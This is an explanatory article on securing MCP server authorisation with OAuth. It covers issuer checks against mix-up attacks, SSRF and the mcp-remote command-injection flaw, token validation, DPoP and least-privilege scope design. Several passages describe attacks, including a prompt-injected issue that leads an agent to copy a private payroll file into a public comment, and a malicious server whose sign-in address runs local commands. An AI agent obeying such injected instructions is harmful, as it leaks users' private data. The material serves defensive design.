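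The remaining safeguard is the `iss` value, which *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett) defines for this purpose. In step 4 the honest server adds `iss=https://sign-in.example` to its response. This differs from the `https://login.calendar.example` that the assistant has recorded, so the assistant stops before it sends the code anywhere.

The honest server doesn't have to sign the value. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett explain that anyone who could alter the response on its way to the client could already read the code in it, and so wouldn't need a mix-up attack.

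What the client does depends on whether the authorisation server's metadata announces `iss` and whether the response includes it:

| Metadata announces `iss` | Response includes `iss` | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceed |

In a mix-up attack, the assistant consults the attacker's metadata, which will omit the announcement. If the honest server sends `iss`, the third row applies and the comparison exposes the attack. If it doesn't, the fourth row applies and the assistant sends the attacker the code. The developer's protection therefore depends on the honest server's operator, and updating her assistant can't make up for a missing `iss`.

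The `iss` check also depends on the earlier check of the metadata document. If the assistant had accepted a document from the attacker that named `https://sign-in.example` as its issuer but listed the attacker's token endpoint, the honest server's `iss` would have matched.

Revision 2026-07-28 only recommends that authorisation servers send `iss`, though MCP's maintainers expect to require it in a later revision. The draft by Parecki and Smith already requires it from authorisation servers that accept metadata documents, but MCP still refers to an earlier version of the draft. Instead of relying on `iss`, a client can use a different redirect address for each authorisation server and check where each response arrives. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise this only as a fallback, because an attacker may be able to bypass it by registering a new client at the honest server.

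### Impersonating a program on the same machine

A metadata document ties redirect addresses to a domain, but `127.0.0.1` and `localhost` refer to whichever computer uses them. The assistant's document can't show which program on the developer's machine is listening at those addresses.

Suppose the developer has installed a malicious package. It starts listening on a free port and opens her browser at the legitimate authorisation server, using the assistant's client ID and its own port in the redirect address. The server downloads the assistant's genuine metadata document, finds a local redirect address in it, and ignores the difference in port, as the rules require. The developer sees the assistant's real name and domain, and if she approves, the authorisation code goes to the malicious program. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the malicious program started the sign-in and has the verifier.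 Checking `iss` doesn't help either, because the value is correct.

The Model Context Protocol requires the authorisation server to show the host name of the redirect address, and recommends an extra warning when a client has only local redirect addresses. This gives limited protection, because the genuine assistant produces the same host name and warning as an impostor. The user's only clue may be that a sign-in page appears when she hasn't just connected anything.

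Proof from the program itself would be stronger. Parecki and Smith describe an arrangement in which the client's maker keeps the private key on its own server, and an installed app must use operating system features to identify itself to that server before it gets a signature. MCP allows authorisation servers to demand such proof but doesn't require it. Hosts that run as websites avoid the problem because their redirect addresses are on the maker's own domain.

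### Attacks on the client during discovery

The address in the 401 response, the authorisation server's address and the endpoints in its metadata can all come from an attacker.

In server-side request forgery, the attacker gives the client the address of a machine that the client can reach but the attacker can't. Model Context Protocol uses `169.254.169.254` as its main example. On the large cloud services, programs ask this address for information about the machine they run on, and the response can include credentials for the cloud account. If a hosted agent followed a `resource_metadata` link to this address and then included the response in an error message, the attacker could receive credentials far more powerful than any token in the sign-in flow. Links to `192.168.1.1` or `localhost` could reach a router's settings page or a local database in the same way.

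Clients should therefore insist on HTTPS and refuse private and reserved addresses, including when a harmless-looking link redirects to one. Address checks are easy to get wrong because the same address can be written in several notations, and a domain can point to a public machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later. Operators of hosted clients can instead send all such requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. A company whose own authorisation server is on a private address will need an exception for it.

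Authorisation servers face the same danger when they download metadata documents, because anyone can present a client ID. Parecki and Smith forbid them to fetch documents from special-purpose addresses or follow redirects automatically, and recommend reading at most 5 kilobytes per document.

The sign-in address is also dangerous because the client opens it on the user's machine. In July 2025 the software company JFrog reported a flaw of this kind in mcp-remote, a program that lets hosts that support only local MCP servers connect to remote ones. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10.

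A malicious MCP server could trigger the flaw in mcp-remote by listing `file:/c:/windows/system32/calc.exe` as its `authorization_endpoint`. mcp-remote then started the Windows calculator instead of opening a sign-in page. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces this to a software library that opened addresses on Windows through PowerShell, a program for running typed commands. With a different address, the researchers could run any command they chose on Windows. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had limited control over what those programs did.

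JFrog also describes how an attacker on the user's local network can alter a legitimate server's replies if the user connects to it over unencrypted HTTP.

JFrog demonstrated the flaw and reported no attacks on real users. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed its exploitation as "none", but that entry dates from the day of publication, so it doesn't cover any later attacks.

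The command ran before the user had signed in, when no token existed, so narrow scopes and short token lifetimes would have made no difference. Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote fixes the flaw. MCP now requires clients to accept only `https` sign-in addresses, except for `http` addresses on the user's own machine during development. It also forbids clients to open any address through a command shell.

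## Checking the token on every call

Once the developer has signed in, the MCP server must examine her token on each call, even if two calls arrive a second apart.

### A decoded token

The `eyJhbGciOi...` in the sample requests is the start of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for access tokens. A JWT has three parts, separated by dots. The first gives the signing method and identifies the key:

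```json
{
  "alg": "RS256",
  "typ": "at+jwt",
  "kid": "key-7"
}
```

The second contains the claims, which are the facts the authorisation server vouches for:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://sign-in.example",
  "aud": "https://code-server.example/mcp",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "iat": 1789999200,
  "exp": 1790002800
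}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the audience and `sub` the developer's identifier. The times count seconds from the start of 1970, so this token is valid from 14:00 to 15:00 UTC on 21 September 2026. The third part is a signature, which the authorisation server calculates from the other two with its private key. Anyone who has the token can read the claims, but changing them makes the signature invalid.

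Some authorisation servers instead issue opaque tokens, which are random strings with no readable content. The MCP server then has to look up each token with the authorisation server. This takes an extra request, but the response also shows whether someone has revoked the token.

### Seven checks

| Check | What passes in the sample | Response on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a token in the `Authorization` header? | `Bearer eyJhbGciOi...` | 401 |
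| Is it genuine? | The signature fits the authorisation server's public key `key-7` | 401 |
| Does it come from the right issuer? | `iss` is `https://sign-in.example` | 401 |
| Is it still valid? | The time is before `exp` | 401 |
| Is this server its audience? | `aud` is `https://code-server.example/mcp` | 401 |
| Does it have the scope this operation needs? | `scope` includes `issues:read` | 403 |
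| May this user do this to this object? | `user-4821` may read the issues of `billing-app` | 403 |

The second and third checks depend on each other. The server's operator should configure the issuer's address in advance, and the server should accept only public keys published by that issuer. If the server fetched keys from whatever address it found in `iss`, an attacker could put their own address there and sign the token with their own key. The operator should also set the accepted signing methods in advance, because whoever forges a token chooses its `alg` value. Some early JWT software accepted the value `none` and skipped the signature check.

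The server checks the token's audience before its scope because a scope has meaning only at a particular service. Another service might also define `issues:read`, but for a different set of issues.

Suppose three more tokens arrive at 14:30, all with valid signatures and all accompanying a call to list the issues of `billing-app`. Each differs from the sample only in the claims shown:

| Changed claims | Where it fails | Response |
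|---|---|---|
| `"iat": 1789995600, "exp": 1789999200` | It expired at 14:00 | 401, `invalid_token` |
| `"aud": "https://calendar.example/mcp"` | Its audience is the calendar server | 401, `invalid_token` |
| `"scope": "profile:read"` | It lacks `issues:read` | 403, `insufficient_scope` |

The second token is the one that the dishonest calendar operator could try to reuse. The code server's refusal looks like this:

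```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="invalid_token",
  resource_metadata="https://code-server.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

A 401 means the client needs a different token, so a legitimate client can renew its access or start a new sign-in. A 403 with `insufficient_scope` means the token is valid but too narrow, and the client can ask the user for broader access.

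If the audience claim is a list, the server checks that the list includes its own address, so a token that lists both the code server and the calendar server would pass at either server. When two MCP servers share a host name, they need different paths in their audience values, so Model Context Protocol recommends that clients use the most specific address they can.

The audience check is easy to leave out because everything works without it until someone misuses a token. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) mentions audience confusion among the failures that led to the stricter rules of revision 2026-07-28. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, said in September that many servers still omit the check.

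### Permission for a particular object

The sample token passes the first six checks on any call to `list_issues`, whichever repository the model names in the arguments. Suppose the model names `clinic-records`, a private repository belonging to another customer of the code host. The developer has `issues:read` but no right to read those issues. The server can detect this only by checking her permissions for that repository.

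The server can check the user's permissions against its own records, or it can call the code host with a credential limited to her account and rely on the code host's permission checks. Either way, the server must take the user's identity from the verified token. If a tool accepted a `user_id` argument and trusted it, the model could supply another user's ID.

Some tools access more than one object. A tool that moves an issue from one repository to another needs a check on both, and a search tool must remove results the user isn't allowed to see.

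A refusal at this stage should not use the code `insufficient_scope`, because the client would respond by prompting the developer to approve more access, and the new token would fail in the same way. Some services return "not found" for both forbidden and nonexistent objects, so that callers can't discover the names of private repositories.

MCP doesn't define how to carry out this check. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), written about the release candidate, lists authorisation of individual requests among the things the specification leaves to whoever runs the server. The check also wouldn't stop the stranger's instruction to copy from `payroll`, because the developer is authorised to read it.

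### The Asana exposure of 2025

A bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project management software company, could have exposed some of a customer's data to other Asana MCP users, according to Asana's notice to customers, quoted in UpGuard (2025). The data included projects, teams and tasks, within the limits of the MCP user's own permissions.

Asana released the server on 1 May 2025 and discovered the bug on 4 June. UpGuard believes the bug was there from the start, which would mean almost five weeks of exposure. In its status messages, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the outage from 5 June as maintenance and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server returned on 17 June. Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand, and it asked them to delete any data they had obtained that wasn't theirs.

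Asana said the exposure did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data.

The statement supports calling this a failure to keep customers' data apart, but it doesn't identify which check failed. Lyons wrote in The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), the editor Lee Neely attributed the exposure to incomplete access control, which let users reach other customers' data if it was of a type they were allowed to see. A server that checked a token's scopes but not access to individual objects would behave this way, and one that mixed up customers in a cache or stored state might too.

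Giving their own agents narrower scopes would not have protected customers, because the requests that could have exposed their data came from other customers' users. Asana notified organisations with at least one user of the MCP server, so those that had never connected to it were probably unaffected.

### Why a server must not forward the client's token

To list the issues, the code server needs a credential to call the code host's API, which is the downstream service in this example. In token passthrough, the server forwards the token it received from the client without checking that the server is the token's intended audience.

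Passthrough is attractive because it is simple and gives the code host the developer's own token. The code host can then apply her permissions, and the MCP server needs no permission records of its own.

If the MCP server and the code host receive the same token, and the authorisation server issued it for only one of them, the other has to accept a token meant for a different service. A token that listed both as its audience would pass both checks, but anyone who stole it from the MCP server could use it directly at the code host.

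Model Context Protocol describes several other risks. A client that can use the same token directly at the downstream service can bypass the MCP server's limits on the rate and content of requests. The downstream service's logs may attribute calls to the wrong party, and the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart. If the MCP server doesn't check tokens, someone with a stolen token can extract data through the server. For these reasons, the specification forbids MCP servers from accepting tokens issued for other services or passing on the tokens they receive from clients.

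Asana now keeps tokens for its MCP server separate from those for its standard API, to limit the damage if someone steals one. A developer who needs both must create two applications.

### Two ways to call a downstream service

The MCP server can obtain a separate token by becoming an OAuth client of the code host. The first time the developer uses the MCP server, it sends her to the code host's sign-in page. The code host's authorisation server then issues the MCP server a token for the API. The MCP server stores this token under the `sub` from her MCP token, uses it only for her calls, and never passes it to the assistant.

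This works even if the MCP server and the code host belong to different companies. The developer may have to sign in twice, and the MCP server now stores valuable tokens. If it retrieved the wrong user's token, it would expose that user's data, and every later check at the code host would still pass.

The other method is token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 defines. The MCP server sends the developer's token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for the code host:

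```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: sign-in.example
Authorization: Basic Y29kZS1zZXJ2ZXI6...
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Agrant-type%3Atoken-exchange
&subject_token=eyJhbGciOi...
&subject_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aaccess_token
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fapi.code-host.example
&scope=issues%3Aread
```

The authorisation server checks whether this MCP server may act for this user at the code host. If so, it returns a new token, which might contain these claims:

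```json
{
  "iss": "https://sign-in.example",
  "aud": "https://api.code-host.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1790001300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://code-server.example/mcp"
  }
}
```

In the new token, the user is still the developer, and the `act` claim identifies the MCP server as the party acting for her. The code host can record both and apply a rule to the pair, for example that she may delete repositories herself but this server may not delete them for her. The new token expires at 14:35, well before the original.

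RFC 8693 also allows an exchange that leaves out `act`. The token then doesn't show whether the developer or a program made the call, so an operator who wants both the developer and the program in the logs must configure the authorisation server to include the claim. If the code host passes the work to another service through a second exchange, the new token can contain a chain of acting parties. Only the user and the latest acting party count in access decisions, and the earlier ones are informational.

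Token exchange requires the code host to trust tokens from `https://sign-in.example`. Such trust is common among services within one company and much less common between companies.

| Credential used at the code host | Whose permissions the code host can check | Position under MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The client's token, forwarded | The developer's | Forbidden |
| One shared credential for the server | The server's, so the server must check the developer's itself | Allowed |
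| A separate token for the developer | The developer's | Allowed |
| An exchanged token | The developer's, with the server recorded as acting for her | Allowed, but MCP doesn't yet define a standard way to do it |

An operator can use token exchange (RFC 8693) today because it happens behind the MCP server and is invisible to the client. The Model Context Protocol roadmap lists the RFC under plans for a standard way for agents to act under their own identity or a user's.

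### Stored state, headers and caches

When a server without sessions has to keep work between calls, it gives the client an identifier, or handle. Suppose a tool starts a review of the developer's code and returns `review-1042`. An attacker with an account on the same server sees that their own review is `review-1043`, guesses the previous number and asks for its results. The attacker's token is valid, so a server that doesn't check who owns the handle will return the developer's review.

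Model Context Protocol recommends handles that nobody can guess, and storing the state under a combination of user and handle:

```text
user-4821:rv_9fK2mQx7TbL4
```

The server takes the user's identifier from the verified token and the handle from the tool call. If the attacker presents the developer's handle, the server looks it up under the attacker's identifier and finds nothing. Random handles alone would not be enough, because a prompt injection could make the agent reveal one.

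In revision 2026-07-28, when a tool needs more input from the user, the server returns a result of type `input_required`, and the client later repeats the original request with the answer. The server needs to run all seven checks again on this new request, because the developer may have lost access to the repository in the meantime. It should also treat any identifier it placed in the returned `requestState` as it would a handle, since the value has passed through the client.

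The server should also check that a call's headers match its body before it decides on scope and object permission, so that it and any gateway in front of it base their decisions on the same call.

Caches can bypass the checks entirely, because a cached answer never reaches the server. According to Model Context Protocol, results that list tools, prompts or resources, and results that contain a resource, must now state how long they stay fresh and whether shared intermediaries may store them. A resource is a piece of data, such as a file, that the server offers for reading. A list of the developer's private files might look like this:

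```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "resources": [
    {
      "uri": "repo://payroll/README.md",
      "name": "Payroll notes"
    }
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

If the server marked this result `public`, a company gateway could store it and return it to a colleague who has no access to `payroll`, and she would learn the file's name. If the server also marked the file `public`, she could read its contents. Any result that depends on who is asking should therefore be `private`, but a list of tools that is the same for everybody can safely be `public`.

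The `ttlMs` value lets the client cache the list of tools for five minutes. If the developer loses access after one minute, her assistant may keep showing the old list for the other four, but the server will refuse the calls. The server can't protect a cached file this way, because the assistant already has the contents.

### Stolen tokens and DPoP

Because the developer's token is a bearer token, a thief who copies it can pass all seven checks. Model Context Protocol notes that requests made with a stolen token appear legitimate to the server.

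Sender-constrained tokens address this by requiring proof that the sender is the client that obtained the token. One version ties the token to a certificate that the client presents when it opens the encrypted connection. Another, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449), puts the proof in the request itself.

With DPoP, the assistant creates a pair of keys before it asks for a token. It sends the public key to the authorisation server, along with a signature made with the private one. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. For each later request, the assistant signs a small proof with these contents:

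```json
{
  "jti": "c81e4f0a-27b5",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://code-server.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1790001000,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo"
}
```

The proof's fields are a unique identifier, the HTTP method, the address, the time and a hash of the access token. The assistant puts its public key in the proof's header. Besides making the seven checks, the server confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token, that the signature is valid and that the fields match the request. Someone who found the access token in a log couldn't produce a new proof without the private key.

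The proof protects MCP calls less well than calls to an ordinary web API. On an ordinary API, reading an issue and deleting a repository use different methods or addresses, so a proof captured from one won't work for the other. MCP sends every tool call as a POST to the same endpoint, and the proof doesn't cover the body. An attacker who captured both the token and a fresh proof for `list_issues` could therefore use them for a different call, if the token's scopes allowed it.

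A server can prevent this by storing the `jti` values it has accepted and rejecting repeats. But revision 2026-07-28 lets any instance of a server answer any request, so the instances would have to share the stored values.

DPoP also does not prevent misuse of the genuine client. Malicious software that can use the private key on the developer's computer can create valid proofs. In the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, Claude Desktop itself made the harmful calls, so it would have signed valid proofs for them if DPoP had been in use.

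Revision 2026-07-28 of MCP doesn't include RFC 9449, which defines DPoP, among the standards it builds on. It specifies that clients send access tokens as `Bearer`, whereas DPoP uses its own label. DPoP also isn't one of the two official authorisation extensions that MCP lists, which are for programs that sign in without a user and for central control by an employer. Some descriptions nevertheless make DPoP sound like an established part of MCP. For example, *What Are Sender-Constrained Tokens (DPoP) in MCP?*, from the training company Practical DevSecOps, describes sender-constrained tokens in MCP as "implemented through DPoP".

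The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 includes finalising the DPoP specification and promoting its adoption, but the working group responsible was still forming. An operator who controls both the client and the server could add DPoP now, but a public server that required it would shut out clients that support only the current specification. Until clients support DPoP, most operators must rely on short token lifetimes and secure storage, and keep the `Authorization` header out of their logs.

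## Setting scopes and asking for more when needed

If the code server offered only one scope, covering everything, every token it accepted would grant access to the whole account, no matter how carefully the server checked the token.

### From tools to scopes

The code server's operator can start by listing what each of the 50 tools can read, change, publish or destroy, then group the tools by resource, because someone who wants help with issues has no reason to grant access to the account's settings. Within each resource, the operator puts read-only tools in one scope, tools that write in another, and tools that make hard-to-undo changes in separate scopes. Two tools can share a scope if hardly anyone would agree to one and refuse the other.

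For the invented server, the result might look like this:

| Scope | Tools | Example | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issues:read` | 2 | Read an issue | Bring private issues into the conversation |
| `issues:write` | 6 | Post a comment | Publish private text in a comment |
| `code:read` | 10 | Read a file | Bring private files into the conversation |
| `code:write` | 14 | Open a pull request | Publish private text, or add harmful code to a branch |
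| `code:merge` | 3 | Merge a pull request | Put harmful code into the main version |
| `settings:read` | 5 | List members | Reveal who has access |
| `settings:write` | 8 | Add a member | Give an outsider lasting access |
| `repositories:delete` | 2 | Delete a repository | Destroy work |

Whether a tool can change data is only a rough guide to how much harm it can do. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes scopes for Cosmo, a WunderGraph product that offers a company's API operations as MCP tools. One tool, `get_schema`, changes nothing but reveals the API's internal structure, so Soormally treats it as a different risk from `get_employees`.

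The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns against catch-all scopes such as `full-access` and against bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. It also warns against changing what a scope covers without giving it a new version. Suppose the operator adds a tool that emails issues to any address and puts it under `issues:read`. Every existing token with that scope could then send data out, although no user had agreed to that.

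*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that OAuth scopes cover types of operation, not particular objects. Separate scopes for each repository would require 8 × 40 = 320 names, and the list would change whenever someone created a repository. The server or a gateway therefore usually has to enforce per-repository limits by other means.

The operator also chooses the scopes a client should request first. The guidance recommends a small set for low-risk discovery and reading. For the code server, `issues:read` is a sensible choice if most sessions begin with issues. Cosmo's clients start with less access, first getting `mcp:connect`, which only lets them connect, then `mcp:tools:read` to list the tools. To call a tool, they need `mcp:tools:call` and that tool's own scope. The first token is almost useless to a thief, but the client has to request more scopes before it can do any work.

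### A refused call and a wider token

The developer has her summary and now asks the assistant to comment on two issues that are duplicates. The assistant calls `add_comment` with a token that has only `issues:read`, and the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="issues:write",
  resource_metadata="https://code-server.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
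  error_description="Posting a comment requires issues:write"
```

This starts step-up authorisation, in which the client obtains a token with more scopes. The assistant combines the scopes it requested before with the ones in the refusal:

```text
{issues:read} ∪ {issues:write} = {issues:read, issues:write}
```

It then repeats the sign-in with both scopes. The developer sees the consent page again and approves. The assistant repeats the call to `add_comment` with its new token, and the call succeeds.

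The authorisation server may grant less than the client requested, so the second call can fail too. Model Context Protocol tells clients to retry no more than a few times and then treat the refusal as permanent. Clients should also keep track of failed attempts, so that they don't soon repeat a request the developer has refused. A program that acts without a user may skip the step-up and stop at the first refusal.

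The client has to include the old scope because the new token replaces the old one. Soormally saw what happens when a client omits it while testing Cosmo with the official example client from MCP's TypeScript SDK. The client connected with `employees:read` and successfully called `get_employees`. When it called `update_employee_mood`, the server required `employees:write`, and the client requested only that scope. The new token allowed writing but not reading, so the next call that needed `employees:read` failed, and the client swapped the scopes back. The browser opened sign-in pages in an endless loop.

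At the time, the specification expected servers to repeat the client's existing scopes in each refusal, and it didn't specify whether clients should add scopes or replace them. Soormally argued that a server should list only the scopes the operation needs and that the client should keep track of the rest, because a server without sessions has no record of earlier grants. Revision 2026-07-28 divides the work this way.

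The current wording is still ambiguous on one point. One passage calls for clients to keep the scopes previously *granted*, and another for them to combine those previously *requested*. If the developer had refused `code:read` earlier, a client following the second passage would ask for it again along with `issues:write`.

Some clients haven't supported step-up. In February 2026, gurudatta-stripe (2026), in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, reported that the code editor Cursor offered no way to approve more scopes during a session, so the user had to log out and go through consent again. The person who replied offered to pass the feedback to Cursor's team, but had trouble finding an MCP server with scopes like this to test because all the ones they used granted the permissions of the user's account. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that an operator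 should test step-up with the hosts its users use before relying on it.

Step-up also doesn't confirm that a person is present when the agent uses a scope. In an example from WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a user grants `admin:write` when connecting a server, and three hours later the agent calls `delete_production_database`. The token has the right scope, so the call goes ahead. RFC 9470 lets a server require a recent sign-in, but MCP hasn't adopted it. If a client responded to that requirement by requesting more scopes, it would gain authority just when there was reason to doubt that a person was present.

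### How many scopes to request at once

A server can ask for more scopes than the refused call needs, to save the user from later prompts. The Model Context Protocol describes three strategies. The minimum approach includes only the scopes for the current operation. The recommended approach adds related scopes that people commonly use together, and the extended approach also adds scopes the client may need soon.

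Suppose the developer, after the comments, asks the assistant to find the code that rounds invoice totals, which needs `code:read`. The operator considers `code:read` related to work on issues and expects `code:write` to follow. The strategies then compare as follows:

| Strategy | Scopes requested when the comment fails | Step-up prompts for both tasks | Tools open while commenting | Tools open at the end |
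|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | `issues:write` | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Recommended | `issues:write`, `code:read` | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Extended | `issues:write`, `code:read`, `code:write` | 1 | 32 | 32 |

The recommended approach saves a prompt and ends with the same token as the minimum approach. But it gives the agent access to ten code-reading tools while it is reading strangers' issues and posting comments, and the agent would not have needed them if the developer had stopped there. The extended approach saves another prompt only if she goes on to ask for a fix. Otherwise, she has given the agent 14 writing tools it never needs.

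Surapani and colleagues argue that a least-privilege mechanism should be judged by wrongly refused calls and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents. A server that names one missing scope at a time adds to that burden with extra prompts that bring no benefit. If a tool both closes an issue and merges code, the server should name both `issues:write` and `code:merge` in its refusal, so that the developer has to approve only once.

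For the code server, the minimum approach is the better choice despite the official label, because `code:read` and `issues:write` together let the agent read private files and publish them. Adding `settings:read` to `code:read` would be less risky, since neither scope lets the agent publish anything through this server.

### Three tasks and a growing token

Even with the minimum approach, the token grows, because the client adds each new scope to the old ones. The developer's requests over two days show the effect:

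| Request | Scopes it needs | Scopes in the token | Tool-repository pairs open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: summarise the open issues | `issues:read` | `issues:read` | 80 |
| Monday: comment on the duplicates | `issues:read`, `issues:write` | `issues:read`, `issues:write` | 320 |
| Monday: find the rounding code | `code:read` | All three | 720 |
| Tuesday: summarise the new issues | `issues:read` | All three | 720 |

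Tuesday's task is the same kind as Monday's first, but the token now covers nine times as many pairs. If the stranger's issue about `payroll` arrives overnight, the agent has permission to read the private file and copy it into a public comment. None of the three tasks needed all the permissions this attack requires. The first task's permissions didn't allow publishing, the second's didn't allow reading files, and the third didn't need permission to comment.

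One remedy is for the assistant to keep separate tokens for issues and code, which is allowed because the rule about combining scopes is a recommendation. This helps only if the host ties each token to one task. If the host chose a suitable token for every call the model wrote, an injected instruction could cause the model to read the file with the code token and publish it with the issues token.

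Token expiry usually doesn't reduce the assistant's access, because the client can renew an expired access token with the same scopes. An authorisation server can decline to issue refresh tokens for grants that include write access, so the developer has to sign in again. But if the assistant still has its list of previously requested scopes, it may ask for all of them at that sign-in. The host should clear the list when a task or conversation ends.

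OAuth also allows a client to request an access token with fewer scopes when it renews, so an assistant that only needs to read issues could request just `issues:read`, without another prompt. Model Context Protocol says servers should accept such reduced tokens. Someone who stole this access token could only read issues. However, the refresh token still carries the full grant, and the client can use it to get the other scopes back without asking the developer. If the assistant did so automatically after every 403, an injected call to `add_comment` would soon succeed. The host therefore has to prevent the client from restoring the other scopes until the developer asks for something that needs them.

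### When the server names no scope

In the sign-in described earlier, the server named `issues:read` in its first refusal. Servers should include a `scope` value there but don't have to. If it is missing, clients following the Model Context Protocol should request every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata. If that list is missing too, the client sends no `scope` value and leaves the choice to the authorisation server.

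The protocol recommends least privilege, but it also has clients request every scope on a list. The official explanation is that a general-purpose client can't judge which of an unfamiliar server's scopes it needs. Requesting all of them leaves the decision to the authorisation server and the user, and avoids a series of prompts. The list is also supposed to contain only the scopes needed for the server's basic functions, and clients can request the rest through step-up.

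The name `scopes_supported` suggests a complete list, so an operator could easily put every scope in it. If the code server listed all eight scopes and left `scope` out of its first refusal, a developer who wanted a summary of some issues would have to consider a request for access to the whole account, including permission to delete repositories. The same guidance warns about the danger of a stolen token with broad scopes, and in its example the client requested those scopes because the server had listed them all.

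Leaving the decision to the user is a weak safeguard, because the user knows less about the scopes than the operator who defined them and may be unable to refuse some without refusing the whole connection. The rationale is right that the client can't choose well, but the operator can. The operator can avoid the fallback by naming a small starting set in every 401 response, and can make it harmless by keeping `scopes_supported` equally short. The short list has no drawback, because when the server later refuses a request, it may ask for scopes that aren't in its metadata.

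A cautious host could go against the recommendation and omit `scope` even when the metadata lists scopes. The access granted would then depend on the authorisation server's default, which might be too narrow to work or as broad as the list.

### When no single grant is the smallest

The advice to request the least authority assumes that there is a single smallest choice. Xu (2026) tested this assumption in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using the permission tables Google and Microsoft publish for their own services.

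Google's tables cover 517 APIs with 23,852 methods, which are the operations a program can call. For each method, the tables list the scopes that authorise it, and any one of them is enough. Of the 23,603 methods that need a scope, 46.0 per cent can be authorised by more than one, and one method can be authorised by any of 73.

Xu compared scopes by the methods they authorise. If M(s) is the set of methods that scope *s* authorises, *s* is no larger than *t* only when M(s) ⊆ M(t), meaning that *t* authorises everything *s* does. A grant may contain several scopes, and it authorises every method that any of them authorises. A grant is sufficient for a task if it authorises every method the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant authorises only some of its methods. A task has no single least grant if two minimal grants each authorise a method the other doesn't.

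The code server would have this problem if it offered only two scopes, one for all work on issues (8 tools) and one for all reading (17 tools). Either would let the agent read an issue, but the first would also let it post comments and the second would also let it read private files, so neither scope is a subset of the other. Adding `issues:read`, which covers only the two tools they share, would solve the problem.

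Xu generated tasks from the tables, usually by taking all the methods that deal with one kind of resource. Of 2,822 such tasks for Google, 90 (3.2 per cent) had no single least grant. For random sets of two, three or five methods, the figure was between 3.4 and 4.0 per cent. These figures are much lower than 46 per cent because alternative scopes often give access to the same methods, or one gives access to everything the other does. For Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of tasks had no single least grant, depending on the type of access. The 33.3 per cent figure comes from only 24 tasks.

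One of the Google cases is a task that reads information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service:

| Scope | Methods opened | Services reached | Methods that change something, by Xu's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Someone worried about damage would prefer the second scope, and someone worried about leaks might prefer the first. Microsoft publishes a privilege level from 1 to 4 for almost every permission, but the level doesn't always help in choosing between them. Two minimal permissions for managing the same kind of access grant are both level 4, although one opens 355 endpoints (addresses in the API) and the other opens 11.

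Xu also asked six frontier models to choose from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones, and told them to add as little authority as possible. In 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0 per cent of the time, but chose the one that opened the fewest endpoints only 74.1 per cent of the time. In 22.1 per cent of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models chose the narrowest 54.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9 per cent when they also saw how many operations each grant opened. A host that lets a model choose scopes should therefore show it how many operations each one opens.

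The percentages are based on tasks built from tables, not requests from real users, who may ask for quite different combinations. The tables also don't show limits on particular objects, such as one repository. Still, anyone following the usual advice to find the smallest scope will nearly always find just one for Google's services. On Microsoft Graph, someone often has to decide which risk matters more, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

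### Calculating the scopes for a plan

A program can also choose the scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The program holds the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. For each request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and the program works out which scopes the plan needs. It asks the user to grant any that are missing, then checks every call against the granted scopes.

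MiniScope builds its picture of the scopes from the services' public documentation. Like Xu, it treats one scope as broader than another if it opens all the same methods and more. It then solves a small optimisation problem, in which x(v) is 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't:

```text
minimise    Σ cost(v) · x(v)
subject to  at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan
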